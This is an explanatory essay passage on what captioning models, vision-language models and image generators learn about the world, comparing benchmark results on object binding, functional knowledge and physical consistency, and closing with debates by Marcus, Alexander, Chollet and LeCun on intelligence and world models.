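Tschannen and colleagues' captioner did much better on SugarCrepe than contrastive models. The table compares it with their matched contrastive model and with people.

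| How the wrong caption differs | Captioner | Matched contrastive model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another object in place of the right one | 91.1 | 94.1 | 100 |
| Another attribute | 88.3 | 84.6 | 99 |
| Another relation | 85.2 | 67.1 | 97 |
| Two objects change places | 79.3 | 61.0 | 99 |
| Two attributes change places | 88.7 | 65.5 | 100 |
| An extra object | 98.6 | 86.4 | 99 |
| An extra attribute | 99.3 | 77.5 | 99 |

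The two highest scores are the least convincing. In these cases, the wrong caption is the right one with something added, such as "and a trash can" in a caption about a fire hydrant on a pavement. A caption's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word-pieces, each below one, so the longer caption tends to score lower whatever the photograph shows. Tschannen and colleagues note that the captioner variant they examined failed here only when the right caption contained a typing error, such as "toliet", which suggests how much the wording itself affects the score.

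The swaps are better evidence, because both captions have almost the same words and length. The captioner beats the contrastive model by 18 points on object swaps and 23 on attribute swaps. But Hsieh and colleagues balanced the cases only against their own two text-only models. A decoder trained on a billion web captions might detect other differences between a person's sentence and ChatGPT's. Tschannen and colleagues don't report a score for their blind decoder on SugarCrepe, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the image.

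### What captioning teaches an image encoder

A better way to find out what a captioner has learned about images is to discard its decoder, which also removes the text prior. Tschannen and colleagues did this with the variant that often had to predict a whole caption from the image alone. They froze its image encoder, attached a new decoder, and trained only that decoder on several tasks, then did the same with the contrastive model's encoder. The table gives results for two sizes of encoder.

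| Task | Captioner's encoder | Contrastive encoder | Captioner's, larger | Contrastive, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (ImageNet) | 81.3 | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 68.3 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 68.5 |
| Questions about scene structure (GQA) | 55.7 | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.3 |
| Questions that require reading text (OCR-VQA) | 62.2 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 61.3 |

Training on captioning alone produces an encoder that recognises objects about as well as a contrastive one and is better for answering questions, especially about text in the image. Both encoders were paired with the same kind of decoder, so the difference must come from the encoders. The captioning encoder's lead on scene structure is small, and OpenAI's original CLIP, which was trained on different data, scored 57.5 on that test at the smaller size.

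Training on caption prediction must have rewarded the network for extracting a lot of information from images. Words on a sign may be a clear example. When a caption quotes a sign, the quoted words are hard to guess from the rest of the caption, so the decoder has to get them from the encoder.

An existing text prior may hinder this learning. In a shorter experiment, Tschannen and colleagues trained the image encoder with a frozen T5 decoder that had already been trained on text. Given ten examples per class, the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet was 42.8%, compared with 48.7% for an encoder trained with a new decoder of the same depth. Letting T5's weights change raised accuracy to 48.6%. One explanation is that the encoder has less to learn when the decoder can already guess the words, but a frozen decoder may also be difficult to train through.

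### Captions from large vision-language models

In 2026, most captioning uses large vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a large language model. They write paragraphs instead of nine-word sentences, and they have a much stronger text prior because their language models were trained on far more text than the decoder of any dedicated captioner.

Researchers still use CHAIR to count the objects these models invent. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks models to describe an image in detail and allows up to 512 word-pieces. Long descriptions make the share of captions with an absent object difficult to compare with the figures from 2018. If each mention of an object has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with two objects contains a mistake 10% of the time and one with twelve objects 46% of the time:

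$$1-0.95^{2}\approx 0.10,\qquad 1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46$$

A description can also be wrong when every object and colour it mentions is in the picture. For example, it might say that the left car is red and the middle one blue when the reverse is true. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of mistake with 9,580 questions about 524 images that show groups of three to six similar objects, such as cars, cups or people. The questions included "What color is the leftmost car?", "Where is the red car?" and "What color is the car to the right of the red car?"

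The text prior helps little here, because all the objects in a group are the same kind of thing. Knowing what colours cars usually have doesn't help to tell the left car from the middle one. A model that could identify the colours present but not match them to the objects would get roughly 40% of the questions right by guessing. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Answer true of another object in the group | Answer true of none of them |
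|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 7.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

(The rows don't add up to 100 because Xu and colleagues count some other errors separately.)

Scores around 80% are good evidence that the best of these models connect colours to particular objects and places. These models still get about one question in five wrong, on pictures that the researchers chose for being clear. The stronger models are much less likely than the weaker ones to give another object's colour or position, but no less likely to give an answer that fits none of the objects. The questions were direct and mostly about colour, so error rates may be different in free descriptions, where a model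 can leave out whatever it is unsure of.

When a model gave an answer that belonged to another object, that object was next to the right one about 81% of the time. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete inside the model. The figure is less striking than it looks, because in a row of $n$ objects, a randomly chosen wrong object is next to the right one with probability $2/n$. This probability is two-thirds for groups of three, which made up most of the groups, and averages about 60% over all the objects. Questions about the car to the right of the red car also raise the figure, since a model that repeats "red" gives a neighbour's colour. There is probably some real confusion between neighbours, but less than the 81% figure suggests.

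### The eye or the language model?

When a large vision-language model gives the colour of the wrong car, the encoder may have mixed up the two cars, or the language model may have used the wrong part of the encoder's output. Xu and colleagues tried cropping the image so that it showed mainly the object in question. In six examples they illustrate, the model then gave the right colour. In those cases the encoder could detect the colour, and the difficulty was finding the right object among several. Over the whole test, cropping helped some models and not others. It also required rewording the question, so the image wasn't the only thing that changed.

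The comparison is cleaner when only the encoder changes. Tschannen and colleagues connected each of their two encoders to the same frozen T5 decoder and trained only the cross-attention between encoder and decoder, which is close to how some vision-language models work. The captioner's encoder scored 63.3 on questions about photographs and 57.8 on reading text, while the contrastive encoder scored 56.8 and 50.2. Because the decoder was the same, these gaps of about seven points come from what the encoders supply and how easily T5 can use it. They are larger than the gaps with a new decoder, which suggests that a captioner's encoder presents its information in a form that suits a language model.

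Relations add a further difficulty, because a model can recognise every part of a description and still fail on the whole. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts and the whole separately, using captions such as "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling." Each of the $N$ objects, attributes and relations in a caption had a wrong version of the caption with only that element changed, such as a chair instead of a sofa. A model passed the combined test if it ranked the right caption above all $N$ wrong ones, and the separate test if it got $N$ short comparisons right, such as "There is a sofa in the image" against "There is a chair in the image".

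If combining the parts added no difficulty, a model would do equally well on the separate and combined tests. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent model that turns images and texts into vectors, scored higher on the separate test by 5 percentage points for captions with objects, attributes and relations, by 12 for objects with attributes, and by 7 for objects with relations. OpenCLIP's gap for objects with relations was 18 points. Two models trained on altered captions scored higher on some or all of the combined tests than on the separate ones.

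But even those two models did worse as captions grew longer. Gandhi and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each extra element. In captions with all three kinds of element, each additional attribute lowered Qwen3's success at spotting a wrong attribute by 3.2 points, each additional relation lowered its success with relations by 2.7, and each additional object lowered its success with objects by 1.9. Adding elements of a kind other than the one being tested mostly helped or made little difference, perhaps because knowing about the living room makes it easier to find the sofa. However, each extra relation lowered Qwen3's success with attributes by 3.7 points.

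This fits what Xu and colleagues saw with rows of similar objects, since objects of the same kind seem harder to keep apart than objects of different kinds. But Gandhi and colleagues' models compress a whole caption into a vector before comparing it with the image, which may lose detail that a model writing a caption word by word would keep. Gandhi and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to encode the parts or fail to match the text with the image.

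Yang and colleagues found that BAGEL answered questions about spatial relations better after drawing a depth map. This shows that a system can have access to spatial information even when its direct answer is wrong, so a wrong description of a scene is weak evidence that the system as a whole has no representation of it. A correct description is also weak evidence that the system represents the scene if the sentence was easy to guess.

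## Function, physics and whether these systems are intelligent

A picture can have every object in the right place and still be wrong about what the objects do. Pedals turn a chain, and a cup with holes in it leaks. In September 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding the world*, argued that an image generator is a step towards general intelligence only if it has knowledge of this kind. He asked three questions about the systems of the time:

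- Can they make high-quality images?
- Can they match their images to the language of the prompt?
- Do they understand the world that the images show?

Marcus answered yes to the first question and found the evidence on the second mixed. He thought only the third bears on general intelligence. A system that turned many sentences into spectacular pictures might revolutionise art without bringing anyone closer to a machine that can reason about the world.

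### Parts that roll on the ground

Marcus's best hint on the third question was a picture from the designer Irina Blok of a coffee cup full of holes that still held its coffee. But nobody can say what an impossible object should look like, and a person might draw the same cup as a surrealist joke. After a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, Marcus switched to prompts with a right answer, such as "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". Other prompts were for a bike with the parts you push with your feet in orange, or a person with the parts that hold things in purple.

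Craiyon, a small public generator once called DALL-E mini, could not handle such prompts. In ten attempts at the purple hands, Stable Diffusion came close once. It also had trouble with "draw a white bicycle with green wheels", which doesn't mention function.

The generator's failure to colour the wheels green weakens Marcus's inference about the other prompts. A generator that can't colour the wheels when the prompt names them would also fail to colour the pedals, even if it had learned what pedals are for. Testing knowledge of function separately requires making the same request twice, identifying the part once by its function and once by its name.

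The computer scientist Ernest Davis came close to doing this in November 2024. OpenAI had built DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT the year before (Marcus and Davis, 2024, *Don't Ride This Bike!*). For *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) gave ChatGPT 17 prompts about object or body parts, including seven from Marcus's essay. He allowed three attempts at each and explained what was wrong after a failure. ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17.

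In several failures, ChatGPT's text was right although its picture was wrong. When asked to make the parts that you push with your feet orange, it wrote that it had coloured the pedals. Davis then asked for only the pedals to be orange, and the next picture was still wrong. For a violin without a bridge, ChatGPT wrote that the strings would lie flat against the body, but drew a bridge all three times. So the language model could identify a part from its function, but that knowledge didn't reach the picture.

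By July 2025, GPT-4o was generating the images, and Davis (2025), in a second report under the same title, counted only 4 failures among the 17 prompts. GPT-4o correctly labelled the parts of a bicycle that roll on the ground and the part of a ladder that you stand on. It still drew a wheelless bicycle with a broken chain, and Davis concluded that it had no idea that a chain forms a loop. It also failed again on the cup with holes. ChatGPT wrote that such a cup would leak and offered to add a solid inner liner, then drew almost the same leaking cup, full of coffee and without a liner.

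After OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, somebody sent Marcus a labelled picture of a bicycle as proof that the system had met his challenge. *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* reports that the rear brake label pointed to the large gear on the back wheel, and the seat stay label pointed to the actual brake. Modern disc brakes sit near that gear, but the bicycle in the picture had an older kind of brake. A system would make this mistake if it combined label positions from one kind of diagram with a drawing from another, but probably not if it modelled how the brake stops the wheel. Marcus then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, which is harder to copy from the web. He found more errors, including a derailleur stuck in the back wheel, though he conceded that the average person couldn't draw such a bicycle either.

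The test has become much harder since 2022, when the question was whether a generator could find the wheels. Reports from other people also vary. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) describes a possum with four of its five labels in the wrong place, and Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (August 2026) reports that labelling still goes badly wrong. Will Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked for a spider without its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. But Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) describes a joke anatomical diagram of a cat with its labels in the right places. People share the pictures that amuse or annoy them, so these examples are weak evidence of how often labelling fails.

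### Knowledge that the prompt only implies

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, tested world knowledge on a larger scale. Their 1,000 prompts mostly avoid naming what the picture should show. A prompt may ask for Einstein's favourite musical instrument, for a candle in space, or for the Statue of Liberty at 10 pm Dubai time, when it is early afternoon in New York. GPT-4o rates each picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt and the knowledge behind it ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$). The score is

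$$\text{WiScore}=\frac{0.7\,C+0.2\,R+0.1\,A}{2}$$

A beautiful, realistic picture of the wrong thing therefore gets 0.3. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.32, so it may have shown very little of the knowledge, depending on how the judge rated its looks. (*KnowVis* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the correctness of the knowledge separately from how well the picture expresses it.)

Niu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts in direct language. "The plant often gifted on Mother's Day", for instance, became "Carnation".

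| System | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Janus Pro 7B | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| BAGEL | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Marcus's prompts lacked this comparison between function and name. Rewriting the prompts closed nearly half the gap between FLUX.1-dev's score and a perfect one, and about two-thirds of the gap for Qwen-Image. The generators could often draw a carnation but couldn't infer it from a mention of Mother's Day, so GPT-4o made that inference for them in the rewritten prompts.

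BAGEL could take many of these steps itself. When it reasoned in words before drawing, its score on the original prompts rose from 0.52 to 0.70, almost as high as its score on prompts rewritten by GPT-4o. It evidently had much of the knowledge but didn't use it when drawing directly from the prompt. Conversely, Yang and colleagues found that BAGEL answered questions about space better after drawing a depth map.

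A language model inside the system isn't enough. Janus Pro generates images with one, yet it scored below Stable Diffusion XL, which got 0.43. NVIDIA's newer generator is similar. It started from the weights of a language model and then learned to predict image tokens (*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, 2026). By itself, it scored 46.3 out of 100 on WISE Verified, an updated version of the test. The same generator scored 88.6 when other language models planned the picture, searched for facts where necessary, and chose the best candidate. Part of the gain probably came from choosing among several pictures, since the system makes up to four by default, but choosing can't help much if none of them shows the right thing.

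That is close to the best results for commercial systems. *RS-Gen* (2026) reports a score of 0.876 on WISE Verified for Google's Nano Banana Pro. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports 0.89 for the earlier Nano Banana on the older version of WISE. Search helps weaker systems too. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) added a search agent to Qwen-Image and raised its score from 0.62 to 0.77, with the largest gain in chemistry, from 0.40 to 0.75.

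A plain diffusion model can learn some of these facts from captions, because captions for photographs of carnations often mention Mother's Day. But the high scores of 2026 are not a reliable measure of what training on images teaches. Where researchers kept the generator fixed and added a language model, that addition accounted for most of the improvement.

Facts like these may also be in the training data, but a rule made up during a conversation is not. In April 2025, Li, Zhang and Cui told GPT-4o to add 3 to every number they mentioned (*Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?*). It agreed and explained in text that 2 would become 5, but when they asked for 2 dolphins, it drew two. It also ignored an instruction that "left" meant "right". In a test of conditional reasoning, they told it to move a scene to a beach only if the first picture contained no cat. The picture did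 contain a cat, but GPT-4o moved the scene anyway.

Li and colleagues report examples but no success rates, and one of the GPT-4o failures they describe can be read more favourably. They asked the model to change a horse's reflection in the water into a lion's, and it changed the horse as well. The model did not follow the instruction, but the resulting scene is more consistent with the laws of optics than the one they asked for.

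### Scenes that obey physical laws

The best generators now make ordinary pictures that look physically convincing. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 an average of 8.80 out of 10 for real-world fidelity and 9.48 for quality. Older models do worse. *How does My Model Fail?* (2025) ranked eight generators by physical errors, with mean counts from 38.0 for FLUX to 74.2 for SDXL-turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL.

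Exact physical conditions are much harder for image models to meet. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 prompts with requirements that a program can check. In one, a compass needle on a boat must point towards the setting sun. The grading software draws a line through the needle and an outline around the sun, then computes whether they meet. A picture passes the strict test only if it satisfies every requirement. GPT Image 2, which had impressed the professional raters, passed 6.1% of the tasks on physical consistency.

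Hu and colleagues also had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2.5. They tested two language models without an image generator by having them write a web page whose code draws the picture. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed under the strict test.

| System | Physical consistency | World knowledge | Hidden calculation | Space and 3D | All tasks |
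|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT Image 2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 | 17.8 | 55.8 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.1 | 10.5 | 38.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code | 27.7 | 26.0 | 53.3 | 28.2 | 37.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 25.6 | 27.5 | 58.4 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

GPT Image 2.5's score for physical consistency tripled when another model worked out what each scene should look like and rewrote the prompt. The image model could therefore draw many more physically correct scenes than it did from the original prompts. The gain was greatest for prompts that required a hidden calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131. Rewriting didn't help with space and 3D, perhaps because a perspective drawing is hard to specify in words.

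In the last two rows, two language models that wrote code did better than every image generator in the study, which counts against the view that a system has to learn physics by generating images. The comparison favours them in some ways, since they had internet access and a program can easily place exactly 23 dice. Their pictures were less attractive, and they still failed almost three-quarters of their physics tasks, though Hu and colleagues chose the prompts to be as hard as possible. The percentages leave out tasks that the grading software couldn't check, so the systems were scored on slightly different sets of tasks.

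Better prompts also improved physical consistency in Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *OmniPhys* (2026), which tested 12 generators on 1,551 cases and found physical weaknesses in all of them. The paper's method of searching for better prompts worked across several generators. A generator's ordinary output is therefore a poor guide to the limits of what it can draw, as Park and colleagues' finding of a hidden ability to draw small blue circles had already suggested.

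### Intelligence as success, as learning and as usable knowledge

Whether any of these systems is intelligent depends partly on what the word means. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one of the most general definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

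Here $\pi$ is the agent, and each $\mu$ is an environment that sends it observations and rewards. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment, so simpler environments count more. No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a practical test for it.

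To apply the definition to a plain diffusion model, one can treat the prompt as its observation and the picture as its action. The model would earn rewards in environments that reward a fitting picture, and do no better than chance in almost all others. It couldn't change its behaviour after a bad result, because it keeps no record of past attempts. The same applies to a captioner, except that its output is words. A unified multimodal model can do much more, since it can pursue a goal stated in words and try again after criticism, as ChatGPT sometimes did successfully in Davis's experiments. All three therefore have some intelligence by this definition, and the unified model has by far the most. The formula measures only how well a system does, so a vast lookup table of correct responses would count as highly intelligent.

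François Chollet rejected this focus on performance in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for tasks on which the system reaches a given level of skill,

$$\text{intelligence}\;\approx\;\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

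A task has high generalisation difficulty if the system's earlier experience did little to prepare it. Success on familiar tasks earns almost nothing.

Stable Diffusion looks weak as a learner. It needed an enormous collection of captioned web images to learn a single kind of task, and its weights then stay fixed, so it learns nothing from one prompt that it could use for the next. Okawa and colleagues' small model learned to draw combinations of properties missing from its training data, but these differed from familiar combinations by only one or two properties.

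Captioners are a somewhat better starting point for learning. Tschannen and colleagues' image encoders could recognise many kinds of object from ten examples of each, though the web captions they were trained on had probably already named most of those objects. Unified models can pick up a new rule from one sentence, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a new rule this way, it could apply the rule in text but not in pictures.

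In 2022, Marcus judged systems by whether they understand the world well enough to reason and act on what they know. Stable Diffusion has some knowledge of depth but can use it only to arrange a picture. To find out how far away the chair is, someone has to train a probe. A captioner can at least report what it detects, and a person or another system can act on the report. These reports are still unreliable about physics. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained vision models to identify violations such as a missing shadow or an object floating above its support. The models scored between 64.0% and 67.8%, where 100% is perfect classification.

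A unified model can meet Marcus's standard in some cases. BAGEL drew a depth map, measured distances on it and used them to answer a question, which is reasoning on knowledge about a scene in the ordinary sense. ChatGPT did not meet the standard in the leaking cup example, because it stated the relevant fact and then drew a picture that did not reflect it.

### Marcus's denial and Alexander's reply

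Marcus asked in 2022 whether a system that doesn't know what wheels are, or what they are for, could be a major advance towards artificial intelligence. In 2026 he took the errors in the tandem as proof that Images 2.0 still lacks functional understanding. His argument relies on how the errors look, since we would expect a misplaced derailleur from a system that has learned which shapes go together on a bicycle but not that the chain has to drive the wheel.

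The best reply to Marcus uses his own concession that most people would fail too. We don't conclude that they lack general intelligence, or even that they have no idea how a bicycle works. Marcus can answer that people have other ways to show what they know. Someone who draws a bad bicycle may still be able to ride one or put the chain back on, whereas an image generator only draws. But researchers can also examine a generator in other ways, such as with probes and diffusion classifiers, and these have found knowledge that the pictures didn't show, so a few wrong pictures can't rule out that a system knows what pedals do.

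Scott Alexander took the opposite side in 2022. According to Marcus, Alexander seemed to treat the progress of image generators as evidence of progress towards general intelligence when he celebrated what he thought was victory in his bet about five difficult scenes. In his posts, Alexander argued that critics kept presenting failures as signs of a fundamental limit, and that larger models kept overcoming those failures. If bigger networks and more data could fix one supposed limit after another, there was less reason to believe in the next one.

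Later results support Alexander's prediction. GPT-4o drew the five scenes and passed most of Marcus's prompts about parts. The cause of this progress is less clear, because a developer can fix a failure by collecting better captions or by having a language model work out the answer first, and neither requires the image generator to become more general. The progress is therefore good evidence that AI systems as a whole became more capable, which is what Alexander cared about, but weaker evidence that training on images produces general intelligence.

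Much of the dispute between Marcus and Alexander is about facts. For example, they can check whether new systems keep failing on unfamiliar machines by agreeing on a set of prompts in advance and keeping them secret. Another part is about what counts as understanding. If a system labelled 95% of unfamiliar machines correctly and made absurd mistakes on the rest, one person might call this understanding with gaps and another imitation that usually works, and no further labelling test could decide which description is right.

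### Learning about the world by generating pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a different objection. He thinks machines need world models in the predictive sense, but that generating pixels is an inefficient way to acquire them. Most of the detail in the next moment of a video, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, is impossible to predict and irrelevant to any decision. A network that has to generate all of this detail uses much of its capacity on it.

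In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed predicting an abstract description of the next moment instead. If $x_t$ is the current frame and $a_t$ an action, training reduces

$$\big\|E(x_{t+1})-P\big(E(x_t),a_t\big)\big\|^2$$

where $E$ is an encoder and $P$ a predictor. The encoder is free to drop the leaves and keep the car. It could also cheat by giving the same description of every frame, which would make the error zero, so training needs an additional safeguard against this.

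LeCun argues that video generators are not a counterexample, even though a video has to show what happens next, because a generator has to produce only one of many plausible videos. An agent deciding what to do, by contrast, needs to know what would follow from a particular action in its actual situation. In *Image generation* (2025), Marcus showed that a video can look fine and still get even a simple process wrong. The prompt asked for a close-up of someone writing a phrase in a daily planner. OpenAI's Sora failed, and in the clip from Google's Veo the words were on the page from the start. Each frame of the Veo clip could pass as a photograph of a person writing, so a test on still images could not have revealed that the order of events was wrong.

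Gabeur and colleagues take the opposite position, holding that learning to generate images does for vision what learning to predict text did for language models. Their evidence is Vision Banana, an image generator that learned to draw depth maps and object masks about as well as specialised systems. They acknowledge that until then the leading methods for learning about images had mostly not been generative. That history favours LeCun, as does DINOv2's lead over Stable Diffusion in El Banani and colleagues' depth test. Vision Banana shows that a generator can catch up, but it doesn't refute the charge that this approach is wasteful, because nobody outside Google knows how much data or computing it took.

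Defenders of generation can also point out that many image generators avoid some of this waste. Latent diffusion, for example, leaves the finest detail to the decoder. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent also learned to play a game by practising in a generated imitation of it. LeCun could reply that a simple game has few irrelevant details, and that the difficulty begins in scenes with many, such as those with leaves or crowds.

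Gabeur and colleagues and LeCun could both be right, because Vision Banana's tests involve finding objects and surfaces in a single image, while LeCun's claim is about planning. To compare the two approaches, researchers could train a pixel generator and an abstract predictor on the same videos with the same amount of computing, then have a robot use each to choose its actions.
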